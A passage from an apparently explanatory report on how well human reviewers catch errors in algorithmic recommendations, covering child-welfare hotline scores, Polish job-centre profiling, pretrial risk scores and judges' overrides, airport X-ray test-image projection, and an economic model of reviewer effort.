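Staff probably managed this because the fault affected only the score. The records system still held the correct history, and the caller's account never went through the tool. Many staff had also learned to read raw records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

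Staff could have produced this result without spotting the errors. If they had ignored the score and judged each call from the records and the conversation, they would still have screened in more of the calls with scores that were too low, because those families really did look riskier. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, but that they might instead have trusted the faulty summary and stopped opening the records.

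Staff didn't ignore the tool entirely, though. In the second analysis, the screen-in rate for calls that were due a flag rose from 65% before the tool to 77% after it, while the rate for other calls fell from 61% to 49%. But the rate for calls due a flag was about the same whether or not the flag appeared. Fogliato and colleagues note that most of these calls still had fairly high scores, and suggest that the tool may have made staff pay more attention to family history in general.

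### What the fault can't show

Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of a score's error from the case's characteristics, so the errors weren't random. Among calls with the same correct score, the odds of a screen-in were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct, and the odds that an investigation led to a case were about 2.8 times as high. The affected families were apparently in more trouble than even a correct score would have indicated, which made these errors easier to compensate for than random ones.

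In the few cases with a wrong flag, the second analysis found a hint of automation bias. The odds that staff screened in these calls were about 2.4 times as high as for similar calls without a flag, yet the resulting investigations were less likely to lead to a case. Staff may have been better at noticing danger the tool had missed than at dismissing its false alarms. The British mammogram readers showed the opposite pattern, coping better with an AI's false alarms than with its misses. A hotline worker has a caller describing the danger, while a radiologist has to find an unmarked tumour alone.

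"Wrong" here also means only that the displayed score differed from the one the model would have produced with correct data. A correctly calculated score can still be a bad prediction, and the fault doesn't show how well staff recognise such scores.

### A smaller racial gap than the tool's

*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) examines what would have happened if the county had always followed the tool. It corrects the researchers' earlier results using better data from the county. The tool alone would have screened in 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff using the tool screened in 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

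Part of that difference arises because the simulated tool selected more children for investigation in total. Fogliato and colleagues held the total constant and found a gap of 15 points for the tool and 9 for staff, although they compared calls involving a Black child with all other calls. In both analyses, the staff's gap was about the same before the tool was introduced. So staff seem mostly to have kept deciding roughly as they had before, rather than correcting the tool's disparity.

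A smaller gap doesn't prove that the staff's decisions were more accurate either. In the original data, the tool was more accurate than staff (51.0% to 46.5%). In the corrected data, staff were slightly more accurate than the tool (50.4% to 48.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is better. They also point out that an investigation can change the outcome the tool predicts, and that staff are not trying to predict the same thing as the tool.

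### A randomised trial in Colorado

The best evidence that staff can use such a score well comes from a randomised trial of 4,681 children in a large Colorado county, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). Teams of about five workers decided which reports to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would enter foster care within two years. The score drew on family history but not on the new allegation, which the workers knew about.

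Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer later hospital admissions for injuries. That result alone could be chance (p = 0.068), but a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit also improved (p = 0.046). Teams that saw the score chose different children to investigate at each level of risk, but the number of investigations didn't change and they didn't investigate more of the high-scoring children. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score prompted them to talk more about family structure and what had changed recently.

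The decisions not to investigate high-scoring children are the most interesting, because they go against the score. Among uninvestigated children with a score of 20, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams hadn't seen the score, but only 0.1 above when they had (p = 0.07 for the difference). When they could see the score, the teams were apparently better at picking out the high-scoring children who could safely be left alone.

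The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because the law requires some investigations regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated the best results the algorithm could have achieved alone. Under realistic assumptions, these were no better than the teams' actual results. The tool's developer co-leads the research programme that includes the trial, which is a reason for some caution, though the hospital records came from outside the agency.

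Workers in another Colorado county used a similar score much less. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) draws on transcripts of meetings in Douglas County that covered 207 reports, some of them with a score. A high score changed only two decisions. Workers welcomed scores that matched their view and never questioned them, ignored scores in the middle of the scale, and explained away those that didn't match.

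The order of events may explain some of the contrast, since a score can't do much good or harm once people have made up their minds. In Douglas County, teams made an initial assessment before looking up the score. In Grimon and Mills's trial, teams looked it up after hearing the allegation and then discussed the case. Neither study tested the effect of this order, and the Douglas County transcripts date from soon after the tool was introduced.

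### The tool's position now

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed 13 of the hotline's staff when the Allegheny tool had been in use for about five years. The tool was still a source of tension, and many staff saw its design as a missed opportunity to complement their own abilities. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), a campaigning newsletter, reports that a federal inquiry into possible disability discrimination by a Pittsburgh-area tool, open since 2022, had published no findings by July 2026. It also reports that the US government is offering child welfare agencies up to ten grants of $400,000 to $600,000 to pilot predictive tools, including at hotlines.

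### Three profiles for the unemployed

The Polish program calculated a person's profile from a computer-based interview at the job centre, with answers chosen from fixed lists. A question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 options, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG. The total score put 2% of people in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. A person's profile determined which kinds of help they could apply for.

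Profile III reduced a person's chances of getting help. Single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to be assigned to it, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. They had no right to appeal against the result (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, *Changing social citizenship through information technology*), so the clerk was the main safeguard.

The digital rights group Fundacja Panoptykon collected statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people. It reported that clerks changed under 1% of profiles, which has become a standard example of rubber-stamping. As with the refusals of Utah's judges, the share of errors that clerks could have corrected depends on how many profiles were wrong. If 10% were wrong, clerks fixed at most a tenth of those, but if only 0.5% were wrong, they could have fixed them all.

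Choosing between these possibilities would require knowing which profiles were wrong, and it's hard even to define a wrong profile. The profile was supposed to reflect a person's "employment potential", which nobody can observe directly. Whether the person later found work doesn't show whether the profile was right, because the profile affected the help they got. Someone in profile III who stayed unemployed may have had poor prospects, or may have needed the training that the profile ruled out.

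The count may also miss some of the clerks' influence. A clerk who helped someone choose among 22 answers could, deliberately or not, affect the profile before the program calculated it, and nobody would record that as a change.

In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. These are the views of offices, not individual clerks, and a useless profile isn't necessarily a wrong one. Still, when most offices wanted the system changed, an acceptance rate above 99% clearly doesn't show that staff thought the profiles were good.

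The rules are a more likely explanation, since, according to HIIG, they made it difficult to change a person's category. Clerks may also have lacked time, trusted the computer or worried about what a supervisor would say. Any of these would produce a low rate of changes, so the rate alone doesn't show which of them applied.

Poland's Human Rights Commissioner referred the system to the Constitutional Court, mainly on the formal ground that parliament should have defined in law which data it could use. The government decided to scrap the system, though not because of clerks' corrections, and *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* dates its end to 2019.

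### Information, time and the right to disagree

Polish clerks could talk to the unemployed person, who could explain things that none of the 22 answers covered. Hotline staff in Allegheny County similarly had the caller's account. The two groups differed more clearly in how freely they could act on this information. Allegheny's staff could screen in a call with any score and screen out most calls without asking permission, while the rules in Poland made it hard for clerks to change a profile. Independent information can't make an approval informative if the reviewer isn't free to act on it.

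Records help only if reviewers have time to read them. In Douglas County, teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, including three on the family's history and four and a half on the new allegation. Utah judges, working alone, took a median of three minutes to review a search warrant. Twelve minutes is short for a decision about a child's safety, but it was enough for a team to form its own view.

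Even in Allegheny County, agreeing with a flag from the tool was easier than disagreeing. Staff could screen in a flagged call without any special step, but they needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out. They still screened out about a third of flagged calls, so the requirement didn't prevent disagreement. Kawakami and colleagues found that organisational pressures affected how much staff relied on the tool, which suggests that the approval rule wasn't the only thing making disagreement harder.

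This asymmetry can make approvals much less informative even if reviewers remain just as good at spotting errors. In an invented example, 10% of a system's recommendations are wrong, and an official can tell right recommendations from wrong ones fairly well, with a sensitivity of 1.5. At first, accepting and rejecting take the same effort. Then the office requires a written reason for every rejection, and the official rejects a recommendation only when the evidence against it is much stronger (the criterion rises from 0 to 1.5).

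| | Equal effort | Reasons for rejections only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 77% | 23% |
| Sound recommendations rejected | 23% | 1.2% |
| Likelihood ratio of an acceptance | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Accepted recommendations that are wrong | 3.2% | 8.0% |
| Rejections that are justified | 27% | 67% |

Two thirds of the rejections are now right, but the change has made the acceptances less reliable. A manager who read the written reasons would be pleased with the change and miss the damage, because acceptances come without reasons. The requirement can still be worthwhile if needless rejections do serious harm, but the office should then expect less protection from each acceptance.

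Britain's Home Office uses a tool called IPIC, which applies a set of rules to immigration records and recommends which case staff should look at next and what action to consider. The department told the ICO, the data protection regulator, that staff accept or reject each recommendation and have no targets for either. It also said that IPIC isn't an automated decision-making tool, because it only makes recommendations.

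Without targets, officials have one less pressure to accept recommendations, but rejecting one may still take more work than accepting it. If they have to explain a rejection but can accept with a click, as in the invented office, a high acceptance rate would be weak evidence that IPIC's recommendations are sound. The Home Office could avoid this problem by selecting a random sample of cases before officials decide them and asking for a short reason for either decision. Comparing rejection rates inside and outside the sample would also show how much the paperwork affects them.

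## Judges overriding pretrial risk scores

Clerks in Poland's job centres changed fewer than 1% of their computer's results. American judges deciding whether to jail people before trial depart from a computed recommendation far more often, in 18% of cases in one large city and in more than half in parts of Utah. These overrides suggest that judges are exercising independent judgement, but a judge can also override a good recommendation for a bad reason. Researchers have tried to measure how often the overrides are right.

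After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, demand cash bail or order detention. Many courts give judges a risk score to help them decide. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use, takes a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history and scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6. It also flags a risk of violence. Local rules then convert the scores into a recommendation.

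A judge can make an error by releasing someone who then misses court or is rearrested (together called misconduct), or by detaining someone who would have done neither.

### What a detained person would have done

Only mistaken releases are visible. A person in jail can't skip a court date, so nobody learns whether the detention was necessary. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, because the decisions under study determine which cases have a known outcome.

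Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and detains 30, and 7 of those released commit misconduct. If release counts as the approval, the remaining error rate is 10%. How well the judge chose depends on the 30 people in jail:

| Detained people who would have committed misconduct | Detection rate | False objection rate | Likelihood ratio of a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 0% | 32% | 1.48 |
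| 3 of 30 | 30% | 30% | 1.00 |
| 15 of 30 | 68% | 19% | 0.39 |
| 30 of 30 | 81% | 0% | 0.19 |

The court's records would look the same in all four rows, even though the judge decides worse than chance in the top row and very well in the bottom one.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) avoids much of this problem by comparing judges who differ in leniency. Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, and have an algorithm pick the 10 riskiest to detain as well. They then compare misconduct among the remaining 80 with misconduct among the strict judge's 80, whose outcomes are also known. If the algorithm's group has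 less misconduct, the algorithm chose the 10 extra detentions better than the strict judge did.

In a simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm could cut crime by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or jail about 42% fewer people without increasing crime. These figures are less certain than the comparison of two judges because an algorithm that decides every case would release some people whom even lenient judges detain, and researchers have to estimate what those people would have done if released.

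### Sixty-two judges against the score

Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm the judges hadn't seen, while Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could see a score and override it. They covered 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. The city's algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges released 54% of those defendants and overrode about 12% of the recommendations to release.

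A judge may override a score simply because they prefer to release more or fewer people. To separate strictness from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, the benchmark was the misconduct rate that would have resulted from releasing the 85% with the lowest scores.

The benchmark includes people whom some judges detained, so the researchers again used differences in leniency. For each score cutoff, they plotted every judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes would be missing. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line often didn't extend far beyond the data.

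Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. This estimate relied on random assignment. Without it, they could only have calculated a range by assuming that either none or all of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released, and that range runs from 0% to 98%. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm. The 90% estimate is unchanged in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

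They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than a lottery with the same release rate. That estimate is much less certain, since its standard error is 14 points and the plausible range runs from about 41% to 97%. The lottery comparison also covers all of a judge's releases, including those that followed the score, so it doesn't test the overrides alone.

The published averages give a rough likelihood ratio for a release. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct, which is 13.2 per 100 defendants. If judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7 per 100 would have committed misconduct. The difference implies that about 1.5 of the 17 detained defendants, or 9%, would have done so, which means they would apparently have behaved better than the released ones. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, meaning that judges were about 1.1 times as likely to release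 a defendant who would commit misconduct as one who wouldn't. Given the uncertainty in the 14.7, the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.94 to 1.24. Across that range, a judge's decision to release someone was almost no evidence that the person was low-risk.

### The judges who beat the algorithm

About 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, and this doesn't seem to be luck. Judges' performance in the earlier half of their cases had a correlation of 0.64 with their performance in the later half, after adjusting for statistical noise.

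The better judges overrode about as often as the others and had about the same experience and politics. Neither a law degree nor a past as a prosecutor made a clear difference. Only a career in law enforcement did, with former police officers 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

So a court can't tell its good judges from its careless ones by counting overrides or approvals. In some settings, frequent overriding is even a bad sign. Angelova and colleagues cite a hiring study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which the managers who most often overrode a recommendation ended up with worse employees.

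To find out what the better judges did differently, the researchers trained one model per group to imitate its decisions, using only the facts that the algorithm had. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The judges in the better group did better than their model, while the other judges did worse than theirs. The groups must therefore have differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have.

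Most of that information, such as the defendant's address, details of the charge and warnings from pretrial staff, was in the same report as the score. Judges generally decided from this report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so they had nothing like the caller's account that helped hotline staff in Allegheny County. The weaker judges were more reluctant than the better ones to release people without a telephone number or with an out-of-state address, although these details are poor indicators of risk. They were also more willing to release people despite warnings in the report that were relevant to risk.

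The weaker judges also set cash bail more often, while the better ones more often used conditions that address a defendant's problems, such as addiction treatment. In a survey, the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

An irrelevant event can change a judge's decisions. Judges sometimes handled the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. A different judge had usually released that defendant, and the case gave almost no information about the next one. Yet over the following four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, with no detectable change in misconduct among those they released. The better judges' rate barely changed. In signal detection terms, the weaker judges had lowered their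 threshold for objecting without getting better at distinguishing defendants by risk.

Angelova and colleagues consider most of their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to say reliably how good a particular judge is, even though the judges had about 600 cases each on average. This makes it hard to let only the better judges override the score and have the rest follow it. Other organisations that want to rate individual reviewers will face the same difficulty, especially if errors are rare.

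### Showing the score at random

Unlike the comparison of judges, a randomised trial can show what judges would have decided without the score. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran such a trial, giving the judge the PSA in a random half of cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the judge required cash bail in 1,891 first arrests from the trial. It counts cash bail as needless if the defendant wouldn't have been arrested again after release without it.

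Random assignment also gets around the problem of missing outcomes. Suppose 75 of every 100 defendants would stay out of trouble if released. Nobody knows that number, but randomisation makes it about the same with and without the score. If the judge releases 60 of these people without the score and 62 with it, seeing the score reduces needless bail decisions from 15 to 13. The reduction would be two whatever the unknown total was, so the trial can measure how much the score changes the judge's error rate, but not the error rate itself.

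The judge agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing the risk score and in 75.5% when the score was on the file, but the overall rate of wrong decisions did not change significantly. A court that measured success by agreement would have recorded an improvement, even though the judge's moves towards the score apparently introduced about as many errors as they removed.

Following the score alone would have led to more needless bail than the judge required, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the result for the 62 judges, because the two studies made different comparisons. In cases where the judge didn't see the PSA, it recommended cash bail 36% of the time and the judge required it 25% of the time, according to counts in a longer 2024 version of Ben-Michael and colleagues' paper. A stricter rule will usually produce more needless bail even if it ranks defendants better.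 Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by holding the release rate fixed.

Whether the judge or the score alone is preferable in Dane County therefore depends on how bad each error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the judge is better if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio the results are inconclusive, and the score alone was not clearly better at any ratio they tried. These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases.

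In a larger trial in four Utah counties, judges overrode the scores in the opposite direction. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests. The judges decided these cases from files on a screen, without a hearing, much as they approve search warrants. The PSA recommended release without cash bail for about two thirds of defendants. Judges who didn't see that recommendation demanded cash bail from about 80% of these defendants, compared with about 72% for judges who did.

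Dane County's judge was more lenient than the PSA, and Utah's judges were much harsher, although the scores work the same way everywhere. Local rules for turning scores into recommendations may explain some of the gap. Still, an override rate of this size probably reflects a court's general attitude to bail more than insight into individual defendants.

Utah's judges had some insight, though. Among defendants whom the PSA would have released but whose judges didn't see its recommendation, 9.8% of those released had a new arrest within two years, compared with 14.0% of those given cash bail. If bail had no effect on behaviour, the likelihood ratio of a release would be about 0.72. The true figure may be lower, because some defendants with cash bail spent part of those two years in jail, where they couldn't get a new arrest. But without adjusting for time in jail, 86% of the people given cash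 bail contrary to the PSA's recommendation had no new arrest.

### Aims that the score leaves out

All these measurements count a decision as wrong if it predicts misconduct badly, but a judge might object that the job involves more than prediction. A judge who releases a risky defendant because the defendant is the only carer for two small children hasn't necessarily misjudged the risk. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* reports a broader version of this objection from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, who regards whom to jail as a philosophical and political question.

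Angelova and colleagues have a fairly strong answer, for the city they studied, to the objection that judges may have aims other than preventing misconduct. The law there allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who pursues other aims is already departing from the job. When the researchers weighted misconduct by its cost to society, to allow for judges who care more about violence than about missed court dates, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer by race, which suggests that the others weren't giving up accuracy for racial fairness. When the researchers grouped defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in each group.

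These tests can only detect aims that correlate with something in the data. They would miss a judge who spares carers or people about to lose their jobs, unless those people are concentrated in one of the groups. But it's hard to see how such mercy could explain a result worse than a lottery, because an aim unrelated to risk would pull a judge's results towards those of a lottery. To do worse, the judge would have to favour people who are riskier than average.

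Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia's use of risk scores in sentencing people convicted of felonies. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but they were systematically lenient towards young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less culpable. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that using the scores reduced reoffending. A study that counted every lenient sentence for a high-risk 19-year-old as a prediction error would make the judges look worse at prediction than they are. Leniency towards young defendants is an unlikely explanation for the bail judges' apparent errors, given the separate results by age.

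Imai and colleagues raise a problem that applies even if preventing crime is the only aim. A risk score estimates what a person will do if released, not whether cash bail would change that. The researchers call a defendant "preventable" if bail would stop a new arrest, "hopeless" if the arrest would happen anyway, and "backlash" if bail itself would lead to the arrest. Preventable and hopeless defendants can have the same high score.

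If a defendant would offend whether or not he is detained, a judge who releases him against the score's advice avoids a pointless detention, but the usual accounting records an error. Imai and colleagues propose weighing the outcomes of both decisions, including regret over detaining someone who would have been safe to release. They don't build a score that does this, and estimating its value requires stronger assumptions than the Dane County analysis used. The existing studies therefore give fairly good evidence that most judges predict misconduct badly, but much less evidence about how often judges detain the people whose misconduct detention would prevent.

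### Following the score for reasons unrelated to risk

Judges also have reasons unrelated to the defendant to agree with a score. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied judges facing competitive partisan elections. Shortly before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but misconduct rates barely changed. The judges returned to normal soon after the vote.

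Recommendations can also protect a judge from blame. Kentucky bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others, and the economist Alex Albright used the difference to measure the recommendations' effect. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) points out that judges' decisions changed even when the predicted risk didn't. Albright's results fit the idea that judges face less blame for a mistaken decision if the algorithm recommended it. If that is right, some of these approvals reflect the judge's exposure to criticism more than the defendant's risk.

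The clearest test would be to change the recommendations but not the cases, and something close to this happened in American immigration detention. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines a tool that stopped recommending release in June 2017. If officers had been judging each case for themselves, they would have begun overriding the tool far more often, because it now recommended detaining people it would previously have recommended releasing. But their override rate for detention recommendations rose only slightly. Supervisors, who were supposed to provide a further check, became more likely to overrule officers who decided to release someone.

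## Airport X-ray screening and inserted test threats

Many airports deliberately test the security officers who review X-ray images of passengers' bags, whereas the change to the immigration tool tested officers by accident. Software adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to a few of the X-ray images to check whether the officers notice them.

Airport X-ray screeners have the same problem as anyone who reviews a reliable machine. Almost every bag is harmless, so letting it through is almost always right, and a screener may never see a real bomb. Letting a bag through corresponds to approving a machine's action, and a bag that contains a threat corresponds to an error by the machine.

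### Rare errors are easier to miss

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When 1% did, they missed 30% and were much quicker to decide that a picture had no tool. In a 2007 follow-up with realistic X-ray images of bags, people missed 20% of targets when half of the bags held one and 46% when 2% did.

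How often each kind of target appears also affects whether people find it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found 27% of these rare items, compared with 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time. A reviewer who reliably catches an AI agent's usual mistakes may therefore miss an unusual one.

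### Less able to see, or less ready to object?

People could miss rare targets because they get worse at telling targets from harmless objects (lower sensitivity) or because they demand stronger evidence before reporting a target (a higher criterion). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was about 1.8 standard deviations higher, a very large effect, but their sensitivity didn't change reliably.

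A change in criterion alone can make an approval much weaker evidence, even if people's ability to detect tools stays the same. If people with the 2005 miss rates wrongly reported a tool in 10% of empty pictures when tools were common, a change in criterion alone would lower that to about 1.3% when tools were rare. The likelihood ratio of a "no tool" answer would rise from 0.08 to 0.30, making each answer weaker evidence that the picture was empty. Cleared pictures would still be much less likely to contain a tool when tools were rare, at about 0.3% compared with 7% when tools were common.

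The size of the average shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that unimpressive results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could also get usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons.

A higher criterion may also mean that people stop looking sooner, rather than that they see a suspicious object and let it pass. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look directly at fewer objects when targets are rare. Stopping early lowers both detections and false alarms, so it can look like reluctance to object in the statistics. Telling reviewers who stop early to object more readily wouldn't help them detect a gun they never looked at.

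Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that new American screeners also detected more targets when targets were common. Across the experiments Caruso and colleagues combined, the shift was no smaller for radiologists and security officers than for novices.

Most remedies for missing rare targets have failed. Researchers in 2007 tried seven, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback after each answer, helped people detect more rare ones, and these bursts also increased false alarms. The new screeners also did better after such a burst.

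Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spread the extra targets through the task instead, much as airports do. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T, which appeared among similar shapes in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. Adding 50 test displays that all contained a T, with feedback, helped people find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without a noticeable rise in false alarms.

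When people had to look for both a T and an O, though, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the tests. Eye tracking showed that the tests drew people's attention towards shapes resembling the frequently tested letter but didn't make them inspect more of the display. If the same is true of baggage, testing screeners mostly with guns will do little to help them detect bombs.

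### How threat image projection works

The airport system is called *threat image projection*. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it works for cabin baggage:

1. The software picks between 1% and 4% of bags and adds a stored X-ray picture of a threat to the image of a real bag, at a random position.
2. The screener examines the image and presses a button if something looks suspicious.
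3. After a press, the system immediately reveals whether the image contained a test. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the false threat. If it didn't, colleagues search the bag by hand or check it for traces of explosives.
4. If the screener doesn't respond to a test in time, a message reports the miss, as Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, explain.
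5. The system records a hit or a miss, and the share of hits becomes that screener's detection rate.

European rules require extra training for screeners whose rate falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise people for their scores.

The messages can change screeners' behaviour as well as measure it. In the laboratory, feedback after every answer made the criterion shift larger, probably because most of it confirmed that there was nothing to find. Threat image projection sends its messages after tests and alarms, so screeners aren't regularly told they were right to clear harmless bags. The tests also make threats seem more common than they are.

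Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see threats in tests may assume a bag is safe once the system displays a message that it contained no test. After an alarm, that message should worry the screener more, because the suspicious object must really be in the bag.

### What the scores measure

Buser and colleagues analysed four years of results from a European airport, covering almost 1.2 million tests of 728 screeners. To find out whether the scores reflected real ability, they compared them with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people hired by the airport tried to get real prohibited items past the X-ray.

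Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item in the covert tests. On average, though, screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected ones. A score of 90% therefore doesn't mean that a screener will catch 90% of real weapons.

Neither kind of test measures the false objection rate. The airport's system counted only how many ordinary bags screeners stopped, and many of those stops were for liquids or laptops that passengers hadn't taken out. If screeners wrongly stopped 0% to 20% of harmless bags, the likelihood ratio of letting a bag through, based on the covert tests, would be between 0.21 and 0.26. That would be better than the ratios for most of the reviewers in the earlier sections.

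The results of covert tests depend heavily on what the testers hide and how they hide it. At the European airport, the odds of finding an item in the most complex tests were about an eighth of those in the simplest. A screener who catches 90% of the simplest items would therefore catch about 52% of the most complex ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners, so the airport's 79% doesn't apply to screeners in general.

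Screeners' scores on inserted threats can be inflated by images they have seen before. The detection rate at the European airport rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from recognizing images. An average screener had 345 tests every six months, or about 2,760 in all. The software drew them from about 2,000 images of at most 500 objects and replaced at least a tenth each year. An object that stayed in the collection throughout would have come up at least five times.

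Screeners also rated about a third of the test images from an international airport as unrealistic in a study by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* A later paper by the same researchers is more reassuring. *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening* (2025) found visible traces of editing in one image out of six, with only a small effect on detection.

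Inserted tests may also add little where a second person already checks everything. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that such tests didn't improve sensitivity over double screening.

### How many planted errors it takes

Ten planted errors are too few to tell reliably whether a reviewer catches 80% of errors or only 50%. With a pass mark of seven, a reviewer who catches half of all errors would pass 17% of the time, and one who catches 80% would fail 12% of the time.

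With 28 planted errors and a pass mark of 19, those chances fall to 4.4% and 3.9%. Fewer planted errors would not keep both below 5%. If 2.9% of items are tests, as at the European airport, it takes about 970 items to include 28 tests. An average screener there would screen that many items in about two weeks.

Comparing two reviewers takes more tests than measuring one, because chance affects both scores. If one reviewer's true catch rate is 50% of test threats and the other's is 80%, each needs about 39 tests to give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the true rates are 80% and 90%, each needs about 200.

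Most airport screeners are fairly good, so telling them apart takes hundreds of tests. Buser and colleagues measured the *reliability* of the scores, meaning the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences in performance. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 214 tests per person on average, and reaching 0.9 took 481. In the last six months of the data, when most scores were high and close together, 0.9 would have required 728 tests, more than any screener had.

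These numbers apply to each kind of error separately. A reviewer can catch 80% of a mixed set of planted errors by finding all the wrong amounts and none of the wrong recipients. Checking five kinds of error takes 140 tests, 28 for each kind.

### Why checking pays less as the machine improves

Economists have a different explanation for missed errors, based on what a reviewer gains by looking. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an organisation that can let either a person or an AI make the final decision. The person can find out which option is better, but only through effort they would rather avoid. They also don't want exactly what the organisation wants, while the AI's choices are closer to the organisation's interests.

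A better AI makes better decisions by itself, but the person then has less to gain from investigating and does less of it. If the organisation needs the person to investigate, it may do better to give them the final say, spend less on making the AI reliable, or even use a biased AI.

A simplified, invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a reviewer earns a benefit *B* for each error caught, and catching a share *d* of errors costs effort worth *kd*²/2 per action, so each further improvement is harder than the last. The reviewer never objects to sound actions. If a share *e* of actions are wrong, the reviewer chooses *d* to maximise

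*eBd* − *kd*²/2

which gives *d* = *eB*/*k*. The reviewer's detection rate is then proportional to the machine's error rate. With *B*/*k* set to 8, 1,000 proposed actions turn out like this:

| Wrong actions proposed | Share the reviewer catches | Wrong actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 50 | 40% | 30 |
| 25 | 20% | 20 |
| 10 | 8% | about 9 |

Cutting the machine's error rate from 10% to 5% lets more errors through, because the reviewer's effort falls faster than the error rate. The machine's error rate has to fall below 2.5% before the machine and reviewer together are safer than they were at 10%.

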